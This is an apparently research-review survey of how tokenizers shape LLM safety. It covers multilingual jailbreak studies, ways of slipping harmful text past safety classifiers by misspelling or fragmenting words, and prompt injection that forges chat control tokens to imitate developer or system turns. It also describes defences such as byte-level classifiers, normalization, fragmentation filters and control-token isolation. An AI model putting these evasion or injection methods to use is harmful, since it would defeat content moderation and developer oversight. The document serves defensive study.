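Most multilingual safety tests start with English prompts, and translations into languages with little training text are often worse. Shah and colleagues used one translation system for nine high-resource languages and another for 13 low-resource or zero-shot languages. Two people per language checked the translations, but a correct translation can still sound unnatural, which may affect the probabilities a model assigns to it.

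Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models with harmful prompts translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. They measured translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Better translations correlated with more harmful answers, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the quality measure. In isiZulu and isiXhosa, the models gave fewer harmful answers but more unrelated or nonsensical ones.

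Poor translation can make a model look safer than it is, because the model fails to understand the request. In a forced choice between two answers, it could instead make the model look less safe by pushing a low sycophancy rate towards one half.

When native speakers corrected the prompts and conducted the tests, harmful-answer rates rose by about 12 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa, 20 in Afrikaans and 1 in Kiswahili. The rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the increase probably came from having people conduct the tests, although Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The correlations also rest on only a few languages.

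Data share doesn't fully explain the differences in harmful-answer rates either. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, but with machine-translated prompts the average harmful-answer rate was 69% in Afrikaans and 62% in Kiswahili. Afrikaans is closely related to English and had the best translations of the four languages. Comparing languages with equal data shares would therefore not isolate the tokenizer's effect unless the translations were equally good.

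## Safety classifiers built on different tokenizers

Many services supplement a chat model's refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels user messages, the chat model's responses, or both as harmful or harmless. The classifier usually has its own tokenizer, which splits the same text into different tokens. As a result, a harmful request can be altered so that the classifier labels it harmless but the chat model still interprets it correctly.

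A classifier with tokenizer τ_C scores a text x as τ_C(x), while a chat model with tokenizer τ_M responds to τ_M(x). Harmful text gets through if the classifier gives τ_C(x) a low score and the chat model interprets τ_M(x) correctly and doesn't refuse. Re-encoding the text on the server doesn't help, because both segmentations are already canonical.

Suppose a spam filter has learned that the token "lottery" is suspicious. If a sender mistypes the word as "lotttery", the filter's tokenizer might split it into [lot, tt, ery], and the filter may not associate these pieces with spam. A large chat model asked to summarize the email would probably still recognize the word.

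Besides the different tokenizers, another possible cause is that the classifier may have trained on different data from the chat model, as Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) point out in *Broken-Token*. Size may also matter. Classifiers often have only 100 to 300 million parameters, and within the Qwen 2.5 family the smaller models handled fragmented words much worse than the larger ones.

### BPE, WordPiece and unigram classifiers

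In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) evaded classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers, but not the classifiers they tested with unigram tokenizers. Other work they cite did evade a classifier with a unigram tokenizer, so their result doesn't show that such classifiers are safe in general.

Developers usually build a classifier by fine-tuning a published model, and each model family comes with its own tokenizer: WordPiece for BERT, BPE for RoBERTa, unigram for XLM-RoBERTa. Schulz and colleagues treat this link as useful because a classifier's model family then predicts whether it is vulnerable. But the families also differ in their pretraining text and training methods, so a difference in vulnerability between them may not come from the tokenizer.

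To build a Polish safety classifier, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fine-tuned three published models in *Baszta* on the same data with the same settings, then tested them on 520 harmful Polish prompts. They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms and averages over categories of harm. HerBERT, which uses BPE, scored 0.601, Polish RoBERTa scored 0.282, and XLM-RoBERTa, which uses a unigram tokenizer, scored 0.158. But HerBERT was also pretrained specifically for Polish. Separating the effect of the tokenizer from that of the model family would require a set of classifiers matched like the TokSuite models.

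### A classifier that learns its own segmentation

A byte-level classifier avoids the fixed vocabulary altogether. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Charformer*, proposed a model that reads bytes and learns how to group them:

1. The model gives each byte an embedding and blends it slightly with its neighbours.
2. It divides the sequence into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and averages the embeddings within each block.
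3. A small learned function scores every block. At each byte, the model converts the scores of the four blocks that contain it into weights that add up to 1.
4. The model takes the weighted average of those blocks, then pools neighbouring positions into patches, which go to an ordinary transformer.

In "cats", the letter "a" belongs to the blocks a, ca, cat and cats. With invented weights, its representation might be

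0.1 · a + 0.2 · ca + 0.6 · cat + 0.1 · cats

The model therefore doesn't have to use a single segmentation, and training can adjust the weights along with the rest of the network. Replacing one letter barely changes the blocks that don't contain it. Inserting a letter is more disruptive because it shifts all the later block boundaries, although the blending in step 1 reduces this effect.

Tay and colleagues compared Charformer with versions of T5, a Google language model, on two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity:

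| Model | Parameters | Civil Comments | Wiki Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword T5 | 220 million | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Byte-level T5 | 200 million | 82.8% | 93.2% |
| Charformer | 203 million | 83.0% | 92.7% |
| Charformer, reshaped with a deeper encoder | 134 million | 83.0% | 93.5% |

Plain byte-level T5 already had most of the advantage over the subword model, so the learned grouping added little accuracy. The grouping mainly improved speed, because combining bytes into patches shortens the sequence. The subword figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of a gap of one or two points.

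### The Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, adopted a byte-level model for its Perspective API, which launched in 2017 and scores comments for toxicity. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) give several reasons for moving to bytes. Fixed vocabularies cope poorly with misspellings, emoji and deliberate disguises, which are common in abusive comments. Jigsaw also ran separate models for individual languages, which handled mixed-language comments badly and required the service to know or guess the language.

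The new classifier is a multilingual Charformer that pools every two positions into one patch. The team built versions with 102 million and 268 million parameters. Half of the pretraining text came from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half from web pages in many languages. Pretraining used an encoder and a decoder, but the finished classifier keeps only the encoder because it produces scores rather than text.

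Lees and colleagues compared it with two subword models. One was a multilingual BERT (mBERT) that they pretrained on the private comments with a custom vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The other was mT5, the multilingual version of T5. Most of the scores below are AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | mBERT, 235M | mT5, 278M | Charformer, 102M | Charformer, 268M |
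|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in 12 languages (AUC) | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| English comments only (AUC) | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Hindi in Latin letters (AUC) | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Mixed languages, API traffic (AUC) | 0.811 | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Mixed languages, public dataset (AUC) | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.945 |
| Emoji-based hate (accuracy) | – | 86.8% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
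| Covert toxicity (AUC) | – | 0.607 | 0.604 | 0.607 |
| Hateful tweets (macro F1) | 51.8 | 57.7 | 53.3 | 55.1 |

The older Perspective models scored only 0.716 and 0.752 on the two mixed-language tests, but they didn't support all the languages involved. Charformer's clearest lead over mT5 was on emoji, after the researchers fine-tuned both models on emoji examples. It did no better than mT5 on covert toxicity, where the insult is in the meaning rather than in particular words, and it did worse than mT5 on hateful tweets. These results are roughly what one would expect if reading bytes helps mainly with unusual symbols.

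The obfuscation test randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the letters in English comments with substitutes that people can still read. All the models performed similarly on the original comments and got worse as more letters changed, but the small Charformer scored higher than mBERT, the smaller mT5 and the older Perspective model at every level of replacement. After fine-tuning on comments with 30% of the letters altered, Charformer fully recovered its original AUC, reaching 0.860. The smaller mT5 reached 0.845, still 0.021 below its score on unaltered text.

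That recovery may not extend to other kinds of alteration. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on one kind of altered text at a time and found that the detectors struggled with kinds they had not seen. But the dataset contains only samples that had already fooled a detector, so it exaggerates how often detectors fail.

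The comparison with mBERT and mT5 doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect either. Charformer was trained on both comments and web pages, mBERT only on the comments, and mT5 only on web pages. Training on informal spelling might explain why Charformer beat mT5 on altered text, but it can't easily explain why Charformer also beat mBERT, which was trained on the same comments. The models also differed in architecture and training procedure.

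### What reading bytes cost in production

Splitting text into bytes makes sequences longer, so Lees and colleagues measured how much of the extra computation their design removed. Fine-tuning a byte-level T5 ran at 18.3 steps per second on their hardware. Adding Charformer's pooling raised this to 26.5, and removing the decoder raised it to 32.9. The larger Charformer, with more than twice as many parameters, ran at 15.0.

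Jigsaw deployed the larger version in December 2021. In production, it took about 200 milliseconds per request at roughly 15 requests per second. In a load test, the smaller version took 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second on a single accelerator chip. Earlier candidates had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow for these languages. The engineers found the new system easier to maintain because a single model covered many languages and they no longer had to match each model with the right vocabulary.

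The model was trained on sequences of at most 512 bytes, a limit that restricts some languages more than others. It allows about 500 unaccented English letters but only about 170 Chinese characters.

At launch, the API used the Charformer for ten new language options, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and mixed Hindi and English. English still used an older model by default, and the Charformer was available only as an experimental option. The obfuscation results were all in English, so they didn't apply to the default English service at that time.

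### What happened to Perspective afterwards

Outside tests suggest that the service became harder to fool. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) resubmitted four comments whose alterations had lowered their toxicity scores in earlier studies. Those studies reported scores of 0.07 to 0.27 for the altered comments, which scored 0.55 to 0.88 in 2022. Four examples are too few to measure robustness, and Ye and colleagues still found room for improvement on a larger set of misspellings collected from real users.

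The change to bytes may not have contributed to this improvement, because the comments were in English. Jigsaw's research page lists the Charformer as a model used in the API, but outsiders can't reliably tell which version produced a given score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained its models without version numbers or a public list of changes. It cites a check in which a later version removed the toxic label from about 10,000 prompts in a standard collection and added it to 232, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. That change is far larger than any difference between tokenizers in the published comparisons.

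The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool and cites lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can still analyse those scores after the closure, but they won't be able to test the classifier on newly altered text.

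### Cleaning up the text first

Developers can also normalize the input without changing the classifier, turning altered spellings back into ordinary ones before tokenization. XGLM's tokenizer does this for decorative Unicode characters. Górski and colleagues added a broader normalizer to their Polish classifier and tested it with six kinds of alteration. The flip rate is the share of the classifier's decisions that change when the text is altered, counting each of the five harm categories separately.

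| Alteration | Flip rate | Flip rate after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing Polish accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several alterations combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Normalizing the altered prompts raised average macro F1 from 0.405 to 0.473, close to the 0.496 on unaltered prompts. The normalizer does not restore missing accents, because that would require guessing. Prompts with combined alterations remained the hardest to classify, and they may also be the most realistic.

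Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because the normalizer reverses alterations they generated themselves. Someone trying to evade detection could choose different alterations. The classifier had also seen look-alike characters, digits in place of letters and missing accents in training, which may be why these caused fewer flips than the other three alterations even without normalization.

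All 520 prompts are harmful, so the test also can't show whether normalization creates false alarms, for example by turning a harmless name or product code into an offensive word. With the same decision thresholds, this classifier already raised false alarms on 57.8% of the harmless examples in one Polish hate-speech test and 85.5% in another.

The errors probably arise because much of the task depends on recognizing particular words. A classifier that only counts words and short character strings scored 0.462 on the unaltered prompts, not far below the neural model's 0.496.

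### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan use fragmentation as a warning sign. BPE gives long tokens to strings that were common in its training text, so text in a cipher breaks into many short ones. Their filter computes

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags any prompt below a threshold. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes 613 characters of a famous English speech in 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A simple cipher keeps the number of characters the same but raises the number of tokens to 294, which gives 2.1. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.92.

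They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each:

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

The filter needs almost no extra computation, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway. But it detects encoded prompts whether or not they are harmful, and five-sixths of the test prompts were encoded, a far higher share than in real traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 were encoded and the filter wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones, then among a million prompts it would flag about 4,000 ordinary prompts and at most 1,000 encoded ones.

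The false alarms would also occur mainly in languages that the tokenizer handles badly. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the filter was much worse at telling encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. If Qwen 3's tokenizer splits Nepali as finely as Qwen 2.5's does, for example, Nepali words would have to average nearly 18 characters to pass the threshold of 2.69. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an average of about 7 would be enough.

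As a remedy, the researchers add GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check. This tokenizer often splits a Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens that are not valid characters on their own. Decoding each token separately therefore yields more characters than the original text contained. This excess identifies the script, so the filter can treat such text differently from encoded English. The check does not help with rare languages written in Latin letters, and the researchers did not examine encoded text in other scripts.

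Computer code could set off false alarms too, since it contains many symbols, abbreviations and invented names. The accuracy figures come from English prompts, so they don't measure how often code would be flagged. The filter could also miss light misspelling, because a few altered words in a long message barely change its average. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest applying the filter to short stretches of text, which would catch more disguised passages but could also flag more unusual names.

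### Keeping user text out of the control channel

Chat models use reserved control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In open-weight models, anyone can look up the text that stands for these tokens. If the tokenizer converts that text into control tokens wherever it appears, an attacker can put it in a user message or web page to imitate an instruction from the developer. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it should only read.

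In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that all of them could convert text in a message into control tokens. A commonly recommended setting still left 56.6% of them exposed, mostly because it did not cover markers for tool use and reasoning. They propose encoding messages with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot convert text into control tokens, so that only the software that assembles the conversation can insert them.

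The remedy doesn't change the model or remove any text, and on ordinary prompts it produced exactly the same tokens as before. It raised five models' accuracy at copying, counting or editing text containing the markers from 8.5% to 59.9%. Deleting the markers instead lowered accuracy to 2.2%.

The effect on attacks was less consistent, since the guarantee covers which tokens the model receives but not how it interprets them. With a basic system message, imitating a new user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time before the change and 92.8% after it, because text that merely looked like a turn marker was often enough. The reserved tokens mattered much more when the system message included an instruction to treat user text as data. In that case, the change reduced success from 98.3% to 50.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% for Ministral 3 8B. Forged tool results also became less effective,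 but the success rate of imitated system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%.

### Chinese characters that remain hard to read

Newer and much larger models still have trouble moderating altered text. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified Chinese posts before and after the characters were visually altered. Some changes split a character into its visible parts (decomposition), and others replaced parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts (cross-script substitution). People could identify over 99% of the altered characters even without context.

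Across 176,916 paired tests, the models missed harmful posts 6.1 percentage points more often after the changes and raised false alarms 4.7 points more often. They kept 75.7% of their originally correct labels, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, because some wrong labels became right. They kept 77.3% of correct labels when only the words that mattered most for the label changed, 81.6% when only the surrounding text changed, and 68.3% when both changed.

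The researchers also showed the posts as images to the ten models that accept image input. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct, measured on a smaller set of 157 posts balanced for this comparison.

| Input | Decomposition | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6 | 76.2 |
| Text, with a warning about altered characters | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Image | 78.1 | 80.7 |
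| Image, with a warning | 79.6 | 81.7 |

Cross-script substitution was harder than decomposition in text but slightly easier in images. Tokenization could explain this reversal. A substituted symbol looks almost the same in an image, but as text it has a different character code and therefore different tokens. Decomposition still produces familiar Chinese characters.

The experiment can't show that the tokenizer is responsible, because the codes themselves change. A byte-level model would also receive unfamiliar input, and mixtures of Chinese with symbols from other scripts are rare in any training text.

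Tokenization also can't directly explain errors a model makes after recovering the message. Wang and colleagues had each model transcribe the post, restore the intended wording and then choose a label. They found acceptable wording but the wrong label in 26.5% to 38.9% of responses, depending on how strictly they compared the transcriptions. The models also mislabelled about 35% of the unaltered posts in the balanced set, so many of these mistakes probably reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

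## Models that read bytes instead of subwords

Byte-level models treat every byte as a token, so each string has only one segmentation. This avoids the weakness, described earlier, of refusal training that leaves other segmentations uncovered. Misspellings still change the model's input, because they change the bytes themselves. In published tests, byte-level models read some kinds of noisy text better than comparable subword models, but a model that can read a misspelled request may still fail to refuse it.

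### How the models group bytes

Google's ByT5 has the simplest design, often called flat bytes, in which every byte has its own position in the network. A passage of 1,000 subword tokens becomes 4,000 bytes or more. Attention, the part of a transformer that compares positions, then makes at least 16 times as many comparisons.

Newer designs shorten the sequence by pooling bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The large network does most of the computation. These designs differ mainly in how they decide where a patch ends.

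The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), published in 2024, uses predictability. A separate small language model estimates the probability p(b) of every possible next byte b, which gives the entropy at that point:

entropy = −Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b)

The entropy is 0 bits if the next byte is certain and 4 bits if 16 bytes are equally likely. BLT starts a new patch where the entropy exceeds a threshold. After "pengui", the letter "n" is almost certain, so the patch continues. After a space, many letters are possible, so a new patch usually begins.

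H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced, learns its boundaries along with everything else. At each byte, it computes one vector from the current position, q, and one from the previous position, k. It then compares their directions:

boundary score = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity of q and k)

The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A new patch begins wherever the score is at least 0.5, and only the vectors at these boundaries go on to the large network.

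Such yes-or-no decisions are hard to train, because a small change in the weights usually leaves them unchanged. H-Net therefore blends each patch with the earlier ones, using the boundary score P:

smoothed patch = P · (current patch) + (1 − P) · (previous smoothed patch)

A score of 1 gives the current patch alone, and a score of 0.5 gives an equal mixture. The output now changes gradually with the score, so training can adjust the score.

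Left to itself, the model might put a boundary at every byte or at almost none. An additional loss discourages both:

loss = N/(N−1) · [ (N−1) · F · G + (1−F) · (1−G) ]

Here N is the desired number of bytes per patch, F is the share of bytes that start a patch, and G is the average boundary score. With N = 6, the loss is 1 if F and G are both 1/6, but 6 if every byte starts a patch with a boundary score of 1. The loss encourages the target without enforcing it, and the trained model averaged 4.8 bytes per patch. It mostly placed boundaries at spaces. A two-stage H-Net, which pools its patches a second time, also formed larger groups, including "the backbone" and "such as".

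### What a single encoding fixes

Geh and colleagues changed only the tokens of a request and kept its text the same. That experiment can't be done on a flat byte model. In H-Net, the patches depend only on the text, so a user can't choose them separately without modifying the network.

A misspelling still changes the input to a byte-level model. Misspelling "cats" as "catz" changes only the last byte, from 115 to 122, whereas a subword tokenizer might replace every token in the word. But in a model that groups bytes into patches, the changed byte can also move the patch boundaries around it. Refusal training on bytes has the same gap for misspellings as refusal training on subwords, since the loss covers only the spellings in the training data.

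Text that looks identical can have different bytes. The letter é can be a single character, stored as two bytes, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, stored as three. A byte-level model receives different input for each form unless an earlier step normalizes the text.

Because UTF-8 uses more bytes for some scripts than others, a flat model also takes three steps to process a typical Chinese character but one for an English letter. Patches can partly compensate for this. A two-stage H-Net that Hwang and colleagues trained on Chinese text averaged 5.8 bytes per patch, or about two characters. On a Chinese test with two options per question, it scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for a version that split text only at spaces and similar characters and 59.9% for a subword model with Llama 3's tokenizer. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question how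 far patches can make up for UTF-8's bias towards the Latin alphabet.

### The HellaSwag noise test

Hwang and colleagues compared byte and subword models on noisy versions of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. They trained all the models on the same English text, with roughly equal computation per byte and without adding any noise. The subword model used GPT-2's tokenizer. The test altered the text in five ways:

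- AntSpeak puts spaces between the letters.
- Drop deletes characters.
- RandomCase switches letters between upper and lower case at random.
- Repeat duplicates characters.
- UpperCase capitalizes everything.

Their robustness score measures how much of a model's ability survives, after subtracting the 25% that guessing would give:

robustness score = 100 · (noisy accuracy − 0.25) / (clean accuracy − 0.25)

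The table shows results for most of the smaller models and the two extremes among the larger ones.

| Model | Input | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 760M | Subwords | 54.5% | 30.9% | 20.2 |
| LlamaByte, 210M | Flat bytes | 40.5% | 30.7% | 36.9 |
| MambaByte, 190M | Flat bytes | 42.0% | 30.9% | 34.5 |
| SpaceByte++, 850M | Patches cut at spaces | 55.7% | 36.2% | 36.4 |
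| H-Net, fixed, 850M | Patches of six bytes | 54.7% | 36.1% | 37.3 |
| H-Net, one stage, 680M | Learned patches | 55.5% | 36.4% | 37.2 |
| H-Net, two stages, 870M | Learned patches | 57.4% | 38.0% | 39.0 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | Subwords | 58.0% | 32.3% | 22.2 |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | Learned patches | 62.2% | 40.9% | 42.8 |

The score can make a weak model look robust, as TokSuite's relative drop did. LlamaByte scores far higher than the smaller subword model, although both get about 31% of noisy questions right, because LlamaByte was less accurate on clean text to begin with. The patch-based models are better evidence of robustness, because they match the subword model on clean text and are five to seven points more accurate on noisy text. Learned boundaries don't seem to be the main reason for this gain, since cutting the text every six bytes worked about as well as a one-stage H-Net.

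Most of the advantage comes from capital letters:

| Alteration | Subword Transformer, 1.3B | Two-stage H-Net, 1.6B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntSpeak | 31.6% | 31.1% | −0.5 |
| Drop | 30.7% | 34.7% | +4.0 |
| RandomCase | 28.0% | 44.1% | +16.1 |
| Repeat | 28.5% | 33.0% | +4.5 |
| UpperCase | 43.0% | 61.7% | +18.7 |

The two changes of case account for about four-fifths of the total difference. Changing case is easy noise for a byte-level model, because the byte for an English capital is always 32 lower than the byte for the lowercase letter. The advantage was only about four points on missing and repeated letters, which are closer to ordinary typing errors. With spaces between the letters, both models scored close to chance. TokSuite's byte-level model likewise did well on English misspellings but not on every kind of alteration.

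Training choices can also change the robustness of a byte-level model. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raised H-Net's target from 5 bytes per patch towards 6.5 during training. They report that this made the models more robust to the same HellaSwag alterations than keeping the target fixed.

### Converting trained subword models

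Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have converted existing subword models instead. Patch-based models suit this approach fairly well because their large network can be the original model's transformer, provided that the patches resemble the tokens it was trained on.

Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model, Bolmo. They first froze the transformer and trained the small networks around it to reproduce the original model's token boundaries, internal states and predictions. They then trained the whole model on about 173 billion bytes of text.

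A model that reads from left to right has trouble copying a tokenizer's boundaries, because a tokenizer can look ahead. Hwang and colleagues give the example of Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits "distill" into "dist" and "ill" but keeps "distinct" whole, so the text up to "dist" doesn't determine whether the token has ended. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. One byte wouldn't settle this example, since both words continue with "i", but Bolmo's boundaries match those of the tokenizer it copies more than 99% of the time.

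Bolmo cannot look ahead when it is generating text, so it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there. Separate parts of the model therefore set the patch boundaries in prompts and in its own output. These parts could disagree, and the same words would then form different patches in a prompt than in the output. Subword models have a similar problem when they generate non-canonical tokens.

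Bolmo also keeps the original subword embeddings. For each byte, it finds the longest subword token ending there and adds that token's embedding to the byte's own. With the eight-token vocabulary from the earlier examples, the "t" in "cats" would get the embedding of "cat", and the "s" would get the embedding of "ts". A misspelling can therefore still change which subwords the model looks up. Minixhofer and colleagues say these embeddings aren't strictly necessary, since a larger encoder works about as well.

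In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B into H-Nets. They first used 30 billion bytes of text to train models that read bytes but still wrote subword tokens. They used another 95 billion bytes in a second stage, in which they replaced the output layer so that the models wrote bytes too.

*One Byte, One Token* converts Qwen3.8 27B to read bytes without using patches. The model's vocabulary already contained the 256 single bytes, so the researchers kept those embeddings and the special symbols and deleted all the merged tokens, which shrank the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They left the rest of the network's structure unchanged and trained the whole model further, mainly on Chinese and English.

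All three approaches preserve most of the original model's ability:

| Original model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Science questions | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge | 56.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | General knowledge | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Mathematics | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Chinese exams | 88.1 | 83.4 |
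| Qwen3.8 27B | Following instructions | 81.9 | 76.2 |

The figures for the 27-billion-parameter model are for answers without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, its instruction-following score matched the original's, but its score on school mathematics fell from 97.0% to 93.0%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's remaining losses to continued training in general rather than to the switch to bytes.

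### Robustness after conversion

Converted models don't automatically gain the robustness that H-Net showed in the noise test. Bao and colleagues repeated that test before and after each stage:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, original | 73.6% | 58.2% | 68.3 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 72.5% | 56.3% | 65.8 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 69.7% | 48.9% | 53.4 |
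| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 73.8% | 54.1% | 59.7 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 72.9% | 53.3% | 59.1 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 71.2% | 50.6% | 55.4 |

The original subword models were the most robust in both families, and the second stage lowered robustness further. Qwen3's general-knowledge score rose from 66.8% to 68.5% during that stage, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have missed the decline in robustness.

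The original Llama 3.2 3B also scores well above Hwang and colleagues' best H-Net, which reached 42.8. The Llama model is about twice as large and was trained on far more text, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of reading bytes. It suggests that scale and training data can matter more for noisy text than the choice between bytes and subwords.

Bao and colleagues traced part of the problem to spaces. The models that wrote tokens had learned to end a patch just before each space, so AntSpeak makes every letter its own patch, and deleting spaces removes the cue. Training on text without spaces raised the Llama model's robustness score only from 59.1 to 59.4. Penalizing boundaries at spaces reduced the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but only because clean accuracy fell more (to 58.5%) than noisy accuracy did (to 44.1%).

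Fine-tuning on noisy text worked better, and it also helped the subword model. It raised the robustness score to 68.7 for the original Llama model, which reads subwords, and to 69.9 for the version that reads bytes and writes tokens. The byte-reading model's lead came entirely from AntSpeak, where it reached 56.1% accuracy while the subword model stayed at 46.6%. The two models were equally accurate on average across the other four alterations, at about 60%.

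### Spelling tasks

Tasks that depend on spelling should favour byte-level models most, but the results are mixed. Minixhofer and colleagues tested several models on the CUTE spelling tasks and on EXECUTE, their multilingual extension:

| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaByte 6.5B | Bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | Bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| BLT 7B | Bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 |
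| Olmo 3 7B | Subwords | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Bolmo 7B | Bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |

The three older byte-level models did worse than Olmo 3, a subword model. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 trained on more text and learned its tokens' spelling from it. Bolmo did much better, but its training data included exercises modelled on CUTE. Bolmo still beat a version of Olmo 3 that had continued training on the same data, so the exercises alone don't explain its lead.

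In *One Byte, One Token*, converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read bytes raised its score on CUTE, a test of character-level understanding, from 75.2% to 84.0%, without training on exercises of this kind. The score for replacing a letter rose most, from 37.2% to 71.2%. The gap was smaller when the models reasoned step by step, with the original scoring 89.4% and the byte version 91.2%. A capable subword model can spell out a word before working on it, so reading bytes mostly lets it skip that step.

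The conversion also damaged some knowledge about Chinese characters. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5% at picking the character that sounds like a given one, and from 63.0% to 47.0% at counting strokes. The original model had learned facts about characters that its tokenizer kept whole, and the byte version had to attach those facts to three-byte sequences. Knowledge that a word is dangerous might be lost in the same way, though the researchers didn't test this.

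### The cost of reading and writing bytes

The flat 27-billion-parameter model is much slower than the original. On the same hardware, both take about 23 or 24 steps per second, but a step produces about 1.45 Chinese characters in the original and a third of a character in the byte version:

| Measure | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| English characters per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
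| Time to read 65,536 bytes of Chinese | 4.5 s | 29.6 s |

The byte version reads more slowly partly because its software is less optimized. Adding a component that drafts several bytes at once made it about 3.3 times faster for a single user, but that figure comes from tests on different hardware.

Grouping bytes into patches avoids most of the slowdown from reading bytes. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for its subword counterpart, when both average the same number of bytes per step of the large network. Developers can train Bolmo further to use longer patches, which reduces accuracy somewhat, and it becomes faster than the subword model at about 6.6 bytes per patch.

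Claims that byte and subword models used equal computation depend on how that computation is counted. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that Hwang and colleagues counted the subword model's embedding lookup as a large calculation, though it takes almost no computation in practice. They estimate that this overstated the subword model's computation by up to 25%. Their estimate assumes a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, the same formula gives roughly 9%.

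Generating text one byte at a time also causes new failures. In *One Byte, One Token*, 46% of the converted model's answers to one set of prompts contained repeated phrases. The usual fix is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but this doesn't work with bytes because nearly every common byte appears within a few words.

### Whether instructions and refusals carry over

A converted model is useful as an assistant only if it keeps the original's trained behaviour. The three conversions try to preserve it in different ways.

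Minixhofer and colleagues copied it with arithmetic on the weights. They took a version of Olmo 3 that had been trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base version, and added the difference to Bolmo:

new Bolmo = Bolmo + (instruction-trained Olmo 3 − base Olmo 3)

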